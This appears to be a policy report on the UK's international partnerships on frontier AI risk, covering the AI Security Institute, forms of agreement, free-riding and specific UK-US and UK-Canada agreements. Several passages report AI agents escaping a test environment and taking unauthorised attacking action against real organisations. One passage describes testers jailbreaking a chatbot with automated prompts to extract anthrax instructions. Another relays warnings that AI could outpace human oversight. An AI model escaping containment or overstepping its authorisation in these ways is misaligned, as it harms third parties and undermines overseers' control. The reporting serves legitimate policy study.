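# International partnerships on frontier AI risk: what they require and what they offer the UK

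## The UK's position in frontier AI and the kinds of agreement countries make

International partnerships on frontier AI are arrangements through which governments, and sometimes companies, test the most capable AI systems, warn each other of dangers, agree on technical rules or share the benefits. They matter most to countries that use these systems without making them, such as the United Kingdom. The UK runs one of the world's largest government teams for testing AI and has a strong research base, but American and Chinese companies own nearly all the leading models.

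### Frontier models and how they cross borders

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is unremarkable now. A single general-purpose model can both write software and explain a laboratory method, whereas older AI programs did one job, such as recognising faces. Nearly all frontier models are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and other data by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Many now work as agents that carry out multi-step tasks, running programs and searching the web as they go.

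Few companies can train such a model, partly because of the cost of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and a handful of others in China. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, told a London defence think tank that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. She did not name the companies (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*).

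A finished model reaches other countries by one of two routes. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface that connects it to other companies' software. The user can be in Leeds and the data centre in Virginia, so a model launched in California can reach Britain the same day. The developer can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which it announced in April 2026, for fear that the model would find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks, according to a New York Times profile published in The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

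The other route is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run and alter the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. Open models lag slightly behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on its hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If the more recent lag holds, a hacking skill that an American company restricts in spring will be available to download by about the end of the year.

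### What the UK has

Britain's main asset in this field is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. It grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even them. That November he announced the institute at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Its first name was the AI Safety Institute. Ministers changed it in February 2025 and said that the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would leave bias and freedom of speech alone. The announcement, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also contained an assurance that the institute's work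 would not change, so the new name may have altered its public image more than its laboratory. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent at the time.)

AISI's core work is running structured tests, called evaluations, of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In some, a computer marks the model's answers to a set of questions. In others, an agent tries to break into a simulated company network, or novices attempt a scientific task with and without a model's help so that researchers can measure the difference. AISI also attacks the safeguards directly. A New York Times reporter watched four of its experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault.

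The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by this summer, according to DSIT (2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records weaknesses in the safeguards of every system the institute had tested. *Our Research Agenda*, also from AISI, includes cyber misuse and crime, dual-use science (research that can cure or harm), AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, and the manipulation of people. Ministers have told the UK Parliament that the institute will test open and closed models from any country.

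The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, besides policy and operations teams. Press accounts of "roughly 100 employees" seem to count only the technical staff. The institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of one of AISI's strategists. DSIT set aside £240 million for AISI over the four years to March 2030, and in October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million this year, and AISI's £66 million is worth nearly nine times that.

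Despite its funding, AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. Changing that would take legislation. AISI relies on developers to grant pre-release access, which lets outside testers examine a model before the public can use it. Accounts differ on how much developers share. AISI claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", while the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how developers train their top models. Both could be true if "development approaches" means safety practices and not training methods, but AISI's wording doesn't make this clear.

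Besides AISI, the UK has skilled researchers. According to DSIT, British research papers across all fields drew 54 per cent more citations than the world average in 2022, the best figure among the major research nations. OpenAI chose London for its first office abroad. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014, and the parent company in California has the final say over its models. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, describes Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which is true of ownership, although a good deal of the development work happens in Britain.

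The UK also has specialist firms. Kendall listed several that design new kinds of AI chip, including Fractile and Olix, alongside the much larger Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone and which the Japanese group SoftBank bought in 2016. Other companies sell assurance, the independent testing and auditing of AI systems. That industry employs about 12,500 people. Most of those jobs probably came about without AISI, which was a year old when the government first published the figure in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore seem to give too much credit to AISI and the Bletchley summit when they describe the industry as having grown up around them.

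### What the UK lacks

No British-owned company makes a frontier model. The government is trying to develop companies that could through its Sovereign AI fund, which began with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. The October Budget added £140 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). One of the fund's first investments was in Ineffable Intelligence, the company of David Silver, a leading scientist during DeepMind's rise. These sums are small for developing frontier AI companies. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic alone might soon be worth $900 billion, more than a thousand times the whole fund.

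The UK is also short of compute. DSIT committed £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a public pool of supercomputers, to twenty times its former capacity. AISI has priority access to the pool, which serves researchers well enough but differs in kind from the private data centres where developers train frontier models.

Private companies could build such data centres in Britain, but electricity is the main obstacle. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that industrial power costs three times as much as in the United States and that some projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. About 80 per cent of the country's working data centre capacity is in and around London, so the regions ministers most want to help have little of it. More public money would not quickly shorten the wait for grid connections, so compute is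 the hardest gap to close at home.

### How UK policy developed

Governments of both main parties have pursued AI for economic growth, and safety was added to the agenda later. The National AI Strategy of 2021, a ten-year plan from Boris Johnson's Conservative government, focused mostly on investment, skills and spreading AI through the economy. Sunak's Bletchley summit of November 2023 focused on the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models and led to the creation of AISI. Labour won power in 2024, and its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 again prioritised growth, with special zones for data centres, more public compute and, later that year, the Sovereign AI unit. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and within days broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the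 Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, where a new AI Taskforce now drives the strategy. In August Henry de Zoete, who had helped to set up AISI, became its permanent director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

### Forms of agreement

Countries can make agreements on AI in several forms, which differ in legal force. The weakest is the joint statement, also known as a declaration or communiqué, which heads of government or ministers endorse, usually at the end of a summit. It creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it faces at most embarrassment and some loss of trust. Because signing carries so little risk, a joint statement can bring in rivals who would sign nothing stronger. For example, the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union.

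A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is more specific. Ministers, departments or agencies sign it to set out what they intend to do together, such as exchanging staff or running a joint test. It is normally not binding either, which British officials signal by writing that participants "will" do things instead of "shall", the word used in treaties. If one side stops cooperating, the other can complain, withhold its own cooperation or leave, but it cannot go to court. An MoU needs no vote in Parliament, so officials can conclude one in weeks, and a later government can drop it as quickly.

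Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, whatever the signatories call it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had bound themselves through the signed minutes of a meeting, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to make a treaty. Governments draft carefully to avoid binding themselves unintentionally.

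Technical standards differ in that governments do not sign them. A standard is an agreed written specification of how to do or measure something. Committees of engineers, companies and officials write it inside a standards body, whose members then approve it. For example, the UK worked within the European Telecommunications Standards Institute on EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI, according to a June 2026 answer to UK Parliament (2026). Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. If a buyer writes the standard into a contract, failing to meet it is a breach of contract, and if a law requires it, a regulator can fine the company or keep its product off the market. Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A standard can therefore constrain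 companies in countries whose governments did not help write it.

Only a treaty binds states from the start. Governments sign it and then ratify it, which means formally accepting its obligations. Before ratifying, UK ministers must lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. If a state breaks a treaty, the others may demand that it stop and repair the damage, or respond with proportionate measures. If the breach is serious enough, they can suspend or end the treaty. They can go to an international court only if both sides have accepted its authority, and no police force enforces its judgments. A treaty usually does not bind companies directly, so each state has to use existing laws or pass new ones to make developers comply. The UK signed one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, in September 2024.

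Countries also choose how many parties an agreement will have, and this choice is separate from its legal form. The two parties to a bilateral agreement can tailor it to what each wants and conclude it quickly, but it then depends entirely on one relationship. Small-group agreements bring together countries with something in common. Examples of such groups are the G7, whose members are rich democracies, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of government testing bodies and coordinated by the UK. The G20 is a larger and more mixed group that includes both the United States and China, and the UK hopes to conclude its proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety there in 2027. Universal agreements are open to every state, usually through the United Nations. Their wording tends to be vague, because almost any government can hold out for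 a weaker text. Any of the legal forms can be used with any number of countries. Two states can make a treaty, for example, and the whole UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024.

### Agreements between a government and a company

Many of the UK's most useful arrangements on frontier AI are with developers rather than other states. In July 2025 the government signed what it called a strategic partnership with OpenAI. CNA reported that OpenAI would share technical information with AISI and expand its London office, and that the two sides would explore investment in data centres and the use of AI in justice, defence and education. The government had reached an agreement with Anthropic five months earlier, and AISI has a research MoU with Google DeepMind.

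Agreements between governments and AI companies are either contracts or voluntary partnerships, because a company cannot be party to a treaty in the way a state can. A contract falls under ordinary national law, so a court can award damages if either side breaks it, whereas a voluntary partnership creates no claim to damages. AISI's access to new models depends on voluntary agreements, and a developer that withdrew would lose the UK government's goodwill and perhaps some of its business.

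A developer is also subject to the government of the country where it is headquartered. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. An agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic gives the UK no say over such a request, because the US government is not a party to the agreement.

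## Why a national AI strategy may depend on other countries

A government can carry out much of an AI strategy without asking anyone abroad. It can build data centres, train teachers and buy software for hospitals. The argument that the UK nevertheless needs agreements with other countries has four premises:

1. Much of what the UK gains from AI will come from models built abroad.
2. Serious harms from AI cross borders.
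3. British law and British capability cannot secure the gain or prevent the harm on their own.
4. Cooperation can do so at an acceptable cost.

Critics of the government's approach usually accept some of these and reject others.

### Gains from models built abroad

In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculated that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee used OECD productivity estimates, so the gain would come largely from offices, hospitals and factories that use AI. Most of them will rent or download a foreign frontier model because no British-owned one is available. The armed forces have the same problem. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that it was harder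 to balance the capabilities Britain wants with "the assurance and freedom of action we need" because development was concentrated in a few overseas jurisdictions, as Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal.

Relying on foreign models does not necessarily mean relying on foreign governments, however. A firm in Leeds can subscribe to an American chatbot without any diplomacy, just as it subscribes to American spreadsheet software, and developers want its business. If American suppliers cut Britain off, users could fall back on open-weight models, which are only a few months behind. Some of the gain from AI will also come from work done in Britain. Cavanaugh and Singer point to AI models for scientific research, a British strength that has attracted companies such as Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery firm owned by Google's parent company.

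This objection is convincing for a solicitor's office, which loses little by using a model that is a few months old. It is much less convincing for people who defend computer networks, because an attacker may already have a newer one. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, most organisations could not buy it. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, and the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event, according to the blogger oliritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Cavanaugh and Singer report that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access. Such access can lapse, as it did for some new models in September. After it resumed, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last, The Indian Express reported.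 Ordinary trade will probably deliver most of the economic gain, but the security gain depends on being granted early access.

### Harms that cross borders

Cyber-attacks are the clearest case, since a model in one country can attack a network in another within seconds. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked real companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Attacks can also start in a country that builds no frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued one of the attacks.

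AI models have quickly become better at the hacking behind such attacks. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that a model can complete alone with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI cautioned that the tests could not show how models would perform against well-defended company networks.

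In late November an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This showed little about whether the attacks came from abroad, because investigators had not yet established who attacked the department and Burnham gave no breakdown of the other reports.

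On 30 November the government published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was accelerating development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. Burnham read their conclusion to the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace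 human control, calls for global action*.

The business magazine Inc. Russia reported the letter's figures in detail. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, compared with about half a day at the start of the year. De Zoete and Burnikell thought automation could speed up AI progress substantially as early as 2027. Even partial automation worried them, because if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Errors those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

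The directors acknowledged that they did not know when development would accelerate or by how much. A shortage of compute or new training data could slow it, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of new models. Many of the figures were the developers' own internal estimates, and they measure how much work AI does rather than how fast the resulting models improve. A nearly twelvefold rise in agents' working hours could produce a much smaller rise in useful discoveries.

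If a Californian laboratory lost control of an AI system, the UK would be affected too, and the government might learn of it late. This is because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

Many harms from AI, however, occur within one country. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists several that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined, including biased decisions, breaches of privacy and people's inability to challenge decisions because they do not know AI was involved. If a British council uses a biased system to assess a British resident, Parliament can correct that without consulting other countries. The premise that a national AI strategy depends on other countries therefore holds for only some serious harms, but cyber-attacks are enough to support it even if recursive self-improvement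 never happens.

### What Britain can do alone

Britain can do a good deal to limit the damage from cyberattacks even when it doesn't prevent them. A hospital with sound backups, for example, recovers faster wherever the attacker is based. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water and extend them to data centres. Companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The October Budget also put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

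Parliament could also set conditions for foreign developers that do business in Britain, such as forbidding them to sell a model to British customers until AISI had tested it. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, told the human rights committee that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. If other developers work the same way, one country's safety rule could improve the model that everyone uses. But a developer with one global model may find it easier to skip Britain, which has about 3 per cent of the world's output, than to change the model to meet British rules.

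British law alone cannot control some AI risks. A criminal abroad who has downloaded an open-weight model can ignore any requirement for AISI certification, and a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only internally has no British sales for Parliament to ban. The government has rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI, which Mondaq argues could work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. That slightly overstates the problem, since ministers could in principle order a data centre in Slough to shut down, but the order would not affect copies of the same model running in Virginia. The claim that Britain cannot manage alone is therefore strongest for harms that begin overseas.

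### Why countries hold back even when agreement pays

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of 20 countries can spend £10 million on AI safety, and that each country's spending prevents £200 million of harm worldwide. The money might pay for testing that finds a dangerous fault before criminals do. Each country would have borne 4 per cent of the harm, so it saves £8 million whenever any one of the 20 acts. (The other 20 per cent of the harm would have fallen on the rest of the world.)

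In a simple example, 20 countries can each spend £10 million on a measure that saves every one of them £8 million. A country that acts alone loses £2 million, although the world as a whole is far better off. If all 20 act, each saves 20 times £8 million, or £160 million, for a net gain of £150 million. But if one country stays out while the other 19 act, it saves £152 million and spends nothing.

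| Countries that act | Net result for each that acts | Result for each that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −£2m | £8m |
| 2 | £6m | £16m |
| 10 | £70m | £80m |
| 19 | £142m | £152m |
| 20 | £150m | none stay out |

A country that joins ends up £2 million worse off than if it had stayed out, however many others are acting. With 19 already acting, joining cuts its net gain from £152 million to £150 million. If every finance ministry reasons this way, no country spends anything and each misses out on the £150 million. Economists use the term "free-riding" for enjoying a benefit that others pay for. An agreement can solve the problem by making each country's spending conditional on the others', provided that the countries can tell who has paid and can deter cheating.

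Small changes to the figures can change the result. A country that bore more than 5 per cent of the harm would save over £10 million by acting alone and would need no agreement. The same would be true of a country that got at least £3 million of private benefit from its own spending, perhaps through skilled staff or an early look at new models. Such benefits may help explain why the UK pays for AISI when most countries could wait to read its findings. The example also assumes that each country's contribution helps regardless of what the others do, which is not true for some dangers. If one country lets a developer train a model that nobody can control, careful testing in the other 19 may do little to prevent harm.

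Free-riding is harder to resist when caution also means falling behind. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A country that slowed down alone would face a bigger loss than a £10 million testing bill. It might lose an industry, and its rivals might continue anyway.

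### What cooperation costs

The premise that cooperation works at an acceptable cost has the weakest evidence of the four. In March 2026 the government was asked in Parliament what assessment it had made of international cooperation's contribution to the AI strategy. In the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Baroness Lloyd (2026) called collaboration "vital" and listed partnerships, summits and international bodies, but did not assess what any of them had achieved.

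AISI and CAISI have jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Such joint work takes little beyond staff time from each side, and both learn something they would otherwise have had to find out separately. It is also much easier to arrange than what Burnham wants from the G20. He has proposed four principles, which Downing Street calls guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Nobody has yet shown that 20 governments can turn those principles into rules that change what a developer does.

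Delay may be the largest drawback. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI's directors think AI development could speed up considerably during 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit. AISI is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, but these will be voluntary. An agreement that everyone accepts may also be weak, especially as the US president has dismissed international guardrails.

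Partnerships can also narrow a country's choices. The technology deal that the UK signed with the United States in September 2025 includes collaboration on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". A government that later wanted strict rules for American developers could find that wording awkward, even though it is not binding. These drawbacks do not show that cooperation is a bad choice, but their size depends heavily on the particular agreement, so they cannot be assessed for cooperation in general.

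### Building capability first

One rival view is that Britain should put its effort into its own capability, because a country without any must accept whatever terms others offer. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam programme, makes this case in detail. It defines AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. The government had committed about £2 billion to AI at the time, and the brief questions whether such spending amounts to sovereignty or to "managed dependence".

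The reasoning starts with the risk of relying on a foreign supplier. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when other governments were restricting exports, Britain had its own vaccine manufacturer, AstraZeneca. A foreign AI supplier could do more damage than a supplier of physical goods, because it can withdraw or alter a service remotely and at once, whereas a hospital keeps the scanner it has bought. Britain's voluntary agreements with AI developers offer little protection in a crisis, when it would matter most. They also give access to today's models without necessarily building lasting skills. Each public service that adopts a foreign system makes the next more likely to do the same, while British start-ups struggle to find a first large customer. The brief cites Tract, an AI company whose founders blamed its closure after two years on a British market that was small, fragmented and resistant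 to change.

The brief proposes fairly modest remedies. The government would buy from British AI companies to give them a reliable first customer, and would use competition law to stop large suppliers locking customers in. It would also support open-source AI and rewrite its partnerships to require joint development and the transfer of knowledge. The brief rejects full self-sufficiency and focuses on which layers of the industry, from chips and data to finished applications, would give Britain the most control.

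Cavanaugh and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, see chip designers such as Fractile and Olix as something Britain can offer the United States and China in return for access to their AI. In their view, industrial assets and influence abroad reinforce each other. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports a more ambitious proposal from the journalist Tom Ough, who argues that Britain could narrow the gap with the two leading countries by building on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres.

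These writers challenge different parts of the dependence argument. The Cambridge brief accepts that Britain uses foreign models and cannot replace them all, but argues that the drawbacks of partnerships in their present form are too great. Cavanaugh and Singer dispute none of the four premises, but add a condition to the last, that Britain will get good terms only if it has something to trade. Ough doubts that Britain must keep relying on foreign models.

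The sovereignty case is a good guide to how to negotiate, but a less convincing reason to put partnerships second. Buying British can hide dependence on other countries without removing it, since a British company may sell the NHS an assistant that runs on an American model. Chip firms and data centres take years to build, while the security problem already exists. Domestic capability mostly protects the benefits the UK gets from AI, and a Britain with its own frontier model would still face attacks from people using models built elsewhere, although it might have better tools for defence.

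### Legislating at home first

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that Parliament should stop waiting to legislate on AI. It found that the British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when someone uses a system, so responsibility falls on the user instead of the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that poses unacceptable risks.

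The human rights committee wants an AI Bill with duties that increase with a system's risk, and a single regulator that can impose penalties. The bill would ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, and require companies throughout the supply chain to check for serious risks to human rights, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee also recommends that Britain join international agreements on AI safety, so it accepts that some harms need a common response.

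Two months later the Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee proposed a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. The committee also wants an international convention.

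Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but no bill has appeared under Starmer or Burnham. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that international principles should come before an AI Bill.

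There is a reasonable case for seeking international agreement before legislating at home. If Parliament legislates first and other countries then agree on something different, developers face two sets of rules and Britain may have to rewrite its own. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft told the human rights committee that fragmentation was already the bigger problem. Technology companies have an interest in saying so, because harmonised rules are cheaper to follow and calls for harmonisation can postpone any rules. But she is probably right that conflicting tests would waste scarce expertise.

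Advocates of legislation concede that British law cannot stop a foreign criminal, but they insist that it can do much more about companies operating in Britain than it does now. They also doubt that waiting would do little harm. Even a successful Manchester Compact would need domestic law behind it to bind developers. Much of the drafting could start now, including the power to demand access to a model and the duty to report an incident. Ministers could fill in the technical details once countries have agreed on them.

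Burnham's proposals strengthen their case. He wants G20 countries to accept that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. The business committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of independent verification of developers' safety claims. Britain is therefore preparing to ask other governments to accept requirements that its own law does not yet impose on developers, and any of them could reasonably ask why.

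## The agreements the UK already has

The UK has joined more than a dozen international arrangements on AI since 2023. Only one, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, is a treaty, and the rest are not legally binding.

A practical way to judge each arrangement is to ask what it requires a party to do that it would not otherwise have done. A non-binding text legally requires nothing, but a specific promise in one still has some force. If two ministers announce that their institutes will run a joint test, someone will eventually ask for the results, and the officials who want to run it can cite the promise when they ask for money. A promise to explore a joint test is worth much less, because a single meeting would fulfil it.

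| Partner or forum | Date | Legal form | Subject | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April 2024 | MoU | Joint work by the two testing institutes | In place in March 2026, according to ministers |
| United States | September 2025 | MoU | Technology Prosperity Deal, with a clause on the institutes | Only partly revived by October 2026 |
| United States | September 2026 | Announcement | Military AI and protection of infrastructure | Under development |
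| Canada | January 2024 | MoU | Compute | Extended by a supercomputing partnership in December 2025 |
| Canada | May 2024 | Joint announcement | AI safety research and testing | Renewed in October 2026 |
| Singapore | November 2024 | Memorandum | AI safety | In place in March 2026, according to ministers |
| Australia | May 2026 | MoU | AI safety and security | New; Australia was still setting up its institute at signing |
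| Ukraine | August 2026 | Declaration of intent | Military AI | Detailed arrangements to follow |
| Norway | November 2026 | Joint statement of intent | Compute, defence, AI security, governance | New; the two sides are exploring options |
| AI summits | From November 2023 | Declarations | Frontier AI risks, later AI more broadly | UK endorsed Bletchley and Seoul, refused Paris |
| G7 and OECD | From 2023 | Voluntary code for developers | Managing the risks of advanced AI | Companies have filed first reports |
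| Council of Europe | September 2024 | Treaty | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed; still unratified a year later |
| United Nations | August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Scientific panel and annual Dialogue | Both bodies exist |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Declaration | Supply chains for chips, minerals and energy | 25 signatories by August 2026 |

### The United States

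The agreement between AISI and CAISI has the longest record. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024. Donelan's written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), presented it as a way to fulfil the promises governments had made at Bletchley.

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the main terms, nearly all of which are intentions. The institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluations, do technical research together, share information and "explore personnel exchanges". The only term that specifies a number is to perform "at least one joint testing exercise" on a publicly accessible model.

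The institutes have done more than that. In November 2024 they published the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they have since tested Kimi K3 together. It is hard to know how much credit the memorandum deserves. Both institutes were new and wanted results, and Anthropic was willing to let them test its model, so they might well have worked together without a formal agreement.

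AISI's own announcement described an agreement to "share model access" as well as research and staff, but the official summary does not mention access to models. The summary also makes all sharing of information subject to national laws and to "contracts". A developer that gave the American institute access to a model under a confidentiality agreement could stop the institute from passing on what it had learned. AISI has therefore had to make its own arrangements with developers.

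The memorandum still appears to operate, although both institutes have changed their names and the US administration has changed. Lloyd told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had agreements "in place" with CAISI and others, and the joint work on Kimi K3 supports this. The two governments restated the partnership in the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which gives the deal's full text, has the institutes working towards best practice in measurement and "exchanging talent".

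The UK-US tech deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, and it commits neither side to any spending. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported in late October that the deal had been only partly revived, with disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules still unresolved. The institutes' cooperation seems to depend more on usefulness and habit than on either text.

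The agreements gave the UK little protection in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. The request interrupted the most valuable part of the relationship without breaching anything the US government had signed. Neither memorandum covers access, so the British government had no clause to invoke. The administration then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan told The Indian Express that he was confident of future testing "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". Close relations may have restored access, and the institutes' years of joint work may have made those conversations easier.

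The UK's newest agreement with the US concerns the armed forces. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reported that Britain's Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce would work with the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are meant to speed up the delivery of AI systems that both militaries can use together, and to help protect infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space".

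Burnham was more tentative at the United Nations that evening. *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told the General Assembly "we are developing" the partnership and gave no further detail. The partnership is therefore better counted as an agreement in preparation. Even when complete, it will be about using AI for defence and may not help AISI examine a frontier model.

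Defence scientists have cooperated for longer. The UK government has a research agreement with the United States and Canada on cyber security and AI, partly so that the three countries do not pay for the same work twice.

### Canada

The UK has signed more agreements with Canada than with any other partner, and the sequence shows how promises change when governments renew them. The first, signed in January 2024, was a memorandum on compute. Most of its language was cautious. For example, the first of its four areas was "exploring opportunities" to give researchers and companies secure and affordable computing power, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*.

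The agreement on AI safety came four months later and was much firmer. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two governments undertook to "put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments", and said that AISI "will share its allocation of priority access" to Britain's public supercomputers with the Canadian institute for joint research. This passes the test better than almost anything else AISI has signed, because computing time is scarce and AISI promised to share its own with an institute that Canada had not yet opened.

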